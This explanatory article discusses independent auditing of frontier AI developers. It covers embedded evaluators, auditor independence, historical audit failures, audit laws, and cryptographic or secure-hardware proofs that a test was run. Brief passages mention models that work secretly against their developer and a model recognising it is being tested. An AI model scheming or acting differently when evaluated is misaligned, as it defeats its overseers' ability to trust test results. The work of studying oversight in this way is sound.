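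Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the government, so the bank can't choose the examiner, end the arrangement or decide which files are relevant. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and wrote most of the rules.

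OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to work secretly against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

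Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if it verifies the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Because a refusal looks suspicious, OpenAI has some reason to cooperate, but readers still might not learn what the employee said.

OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that access to "some of the same internal resources" as researchers is less than Altman promised. That seems right based on the published terms, although OpenAI calls this only the first phase.

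### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on interviews need employees who are willing to talk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

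OpenAI denied punishing anybody for raising safety concerns and said it still supported outside evaluation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to cut ties with METR, but METR was among the evaluators OpenAI signed up in November.

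Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence against the researchers. But the dismissals could make interviews less useful even if OpenAI acted fairly, because employees who don't know which remarks might get them fired will probably say little. A company could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

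### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no developer can threaten its income. But a developer can still refuse to work with it again, and METR can't do a deep assessment without access. Even so, it has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports more than once. Most future auditors will probably have to charge fees, and there is a good deal of evidence from other industries on how fees affect an auditor's judgement.

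*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best of this evidence, from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required polluting factories to have regular audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For 233 of 473 factories, selected at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors randomly and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random fifth of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

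Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a dirty factory as clean. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

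The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each of them contributed. The repeated measurements were probably important, however. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and somebody rechecks a random fifth, the chance that at least one false reading gets a second look is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 89 per cent.

AI regulators could copy most of this system. A levy on developers could pay for audits, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests and record searches. Assigning auditors at random is harder because few organisations have the necessary skills, and developers worry about sharing secrets with more of them. Paying auditors for accuracy is harder still because nobody knows a model's true risk of causing a catastrophe, whereas a technician can check a smoke reading by measuring again. A regulator could instead plant harmless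 flaws in a test system or a set of records and reward auditors for finding them.

Enron, an American energy company, shows how selling other services to a client can compromise an auditor. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Congress responded the next year by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of the board of directors, rather than the managers, has to hire the auditor.

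The new body's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind 40 per cent of the audits they examined in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. They chose some of these audits because they looked risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A gap doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Still, these auditors had decades of experience, detailed standards and a regulator watching them, and they often failed to collect enough evidence. New AI auditors are unlikely to do better without inspection. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

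The credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P used to earn their money from investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average when only Moody's charged issuers, and that S&P's ratings rose to match after S&P began charging them too.

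An issuer can also ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most generous. This became very profitable before 2008, when banks were selling thousands of complicated mortgage securities. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad models and falling house prices contributed, so payment by issuers can't explain all the downgrades.

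An AI developer could shop for a lenient auditor in the same way. This would be harder if it had to name every auditor it approached and explain why it rejected any of them. Brundage and colleagues would also standardise the terms of audits, require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers, and, at level 3, require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose a reviewer independently of the company's managers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but hadn't done so for the August report. A reviewer chosen by the trust would still depend on Anthropic for access.

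### What audit laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025, California legislators introduced AB 1405, which provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. They also introduced SB 813, which in its original form would have let approved private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence if somebody sued over harm from their models.

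The legal defence in SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. The certifiers would compete for customers, as the rating agencies did. A legislature offering this defence would need somebody to inspect the certifiers, and might deny it to developers that had withheld information from the certifiers.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias and to publish a summary of each audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit summaries from only 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13.

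The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers only software that largely replaces or heavily influences a human decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such software, may have interpreted the law narrowly or may be ignoring it, and a job applicant can't tell which. Employers also have a reason not to publish, since an audit with unfavorable results could help someone sue them for discrimination.

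The city did little to check whether companies complied. It relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A law on frontier AI could avoid part of this problem by naming the developers it covers, or by requiring every large developer to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one.

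### Proving that a test took place

A developer can sometimes prove that it ran a particular test on a particular model without revealing the weights. It first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short number calculated from all the weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different model with the same fingerprint. The developer then proves that the model with this fingerprint produced the reported answers.

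Secure hardware is the more practical method. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends in encrypted model weights, and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions. Each hands over its decryption key only after the chip has identified the program it will run. The program carries out the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The test stays secret from the developer, which never sees the questions.

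Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this method on Nvidia's H100 chips, run by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial involved only small models that weren't in commercial use. Speed doesn't appear to be the main obstacle. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the H100's secure mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent and barely slowed larger models.

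The security is weaker than the manufacturers' descriptions suggest. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD chips. With those keys an attacker can forge the signed statements, including some used to verify Nvidia's processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has when it tests a model in its own data centre. An evaluator who doesn't trust the developer should therefore have the test run somewhere else.

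A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the hardware. It is a mathematical demonstration that a calculation is correct, and it reveals nothing else about the hidden numbers. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose somebody claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns. Recalculating the product in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and see whether

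*A*(*B r*) = *C r*.

This takes only about 300 million multiplications. A wrong *C* will almost certainly fail the check if the numbers in *r* come from a large enough range. Proof systems combine related random checks with cryptography that lets the checker work without seeing *A* or *B*.

Producing the proof is still very slow. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took under 15 minutes. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reported about 150 seconds for each token produced by an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At that speed, a test with 400 questions and 500-token answers would need about 347 days of computing. Many computers could share the work, but frontier models are probably far larger, so for now a developer could feasibly prove only a few of a model's answers this way.

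Neither method can show that the developer chose the right test. The developer could prove that a model gave no harmful answers to 400 questions when all of them were too easy, or test 27 versions and publish the proof for the best one. The model may also have recognised the test. Customers might be using a different model from the one tested, unless the chip also signs the answers they receive. An auditor can check most of these possibilities by reading the test logs, comparing the tested model's fingerprint with that of the model in use and asking the staff why they chose those questions.
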